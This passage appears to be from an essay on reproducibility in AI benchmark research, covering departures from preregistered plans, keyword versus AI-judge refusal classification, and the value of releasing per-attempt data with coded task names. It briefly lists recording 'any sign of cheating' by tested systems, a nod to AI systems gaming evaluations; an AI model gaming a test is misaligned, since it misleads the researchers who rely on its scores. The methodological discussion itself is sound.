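A plan does not guarantee that researchers follow it or that their measurements are correct. An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* classified refusals by matching keywords, although the plan specified an AI judge. The two methods agreed poorly, and keyword matching would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The current version uses the AI judge and lists its remaining departures from the plan, including a different main equation and a sixth system. Readers can compare the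 paper with the plan to decide whether those changes matter.

A reanalysis should also check whether experiments are labelled correctly as confirmatory or exploratory. The February post describes an experiment on question formats as preregistered and confirmatory, while the October version calls it exploratory, with a design frozen before data collection. The estimated difference between open-ended and multiple-choice scores on BBQ also fell from 16.2 points in February to 4.8 in October.

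Released data let other people try analysis choices that the original team never considered. In slides on transparent statistics, Bayesian Spectacles (2018) recommends that independent laboratories examine the sensitivity of results, and notes that shared data let peer reviewers propose and run alternative analyses. Average scores are not enough for this. The correction that changed thirteen of Gringras's contrasts required knowing which responses belonged to the same question, which a table of pass rates does not show.

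The most useful data release for reanalysing a trend has one row per attempt, with the system and its release date, the task and its family, the human time and its source, the outcome, the version of the test software, and any sign of cheating. Nguyen and Fithian could test METR's success curve because METR had published results at this level of detail. ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger contractors had done the harder tasks, because that information was missing.

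Test developers have a good reason to keep their tasks private, since a published task can end up in the training data of later systems. They can still release the outcomes, with codes in place of the task names. Outsiders could then repeat nearly all of the statistical analysis, though they would have to rely on the testers to read the responses and find errors such as the misread pronoun.
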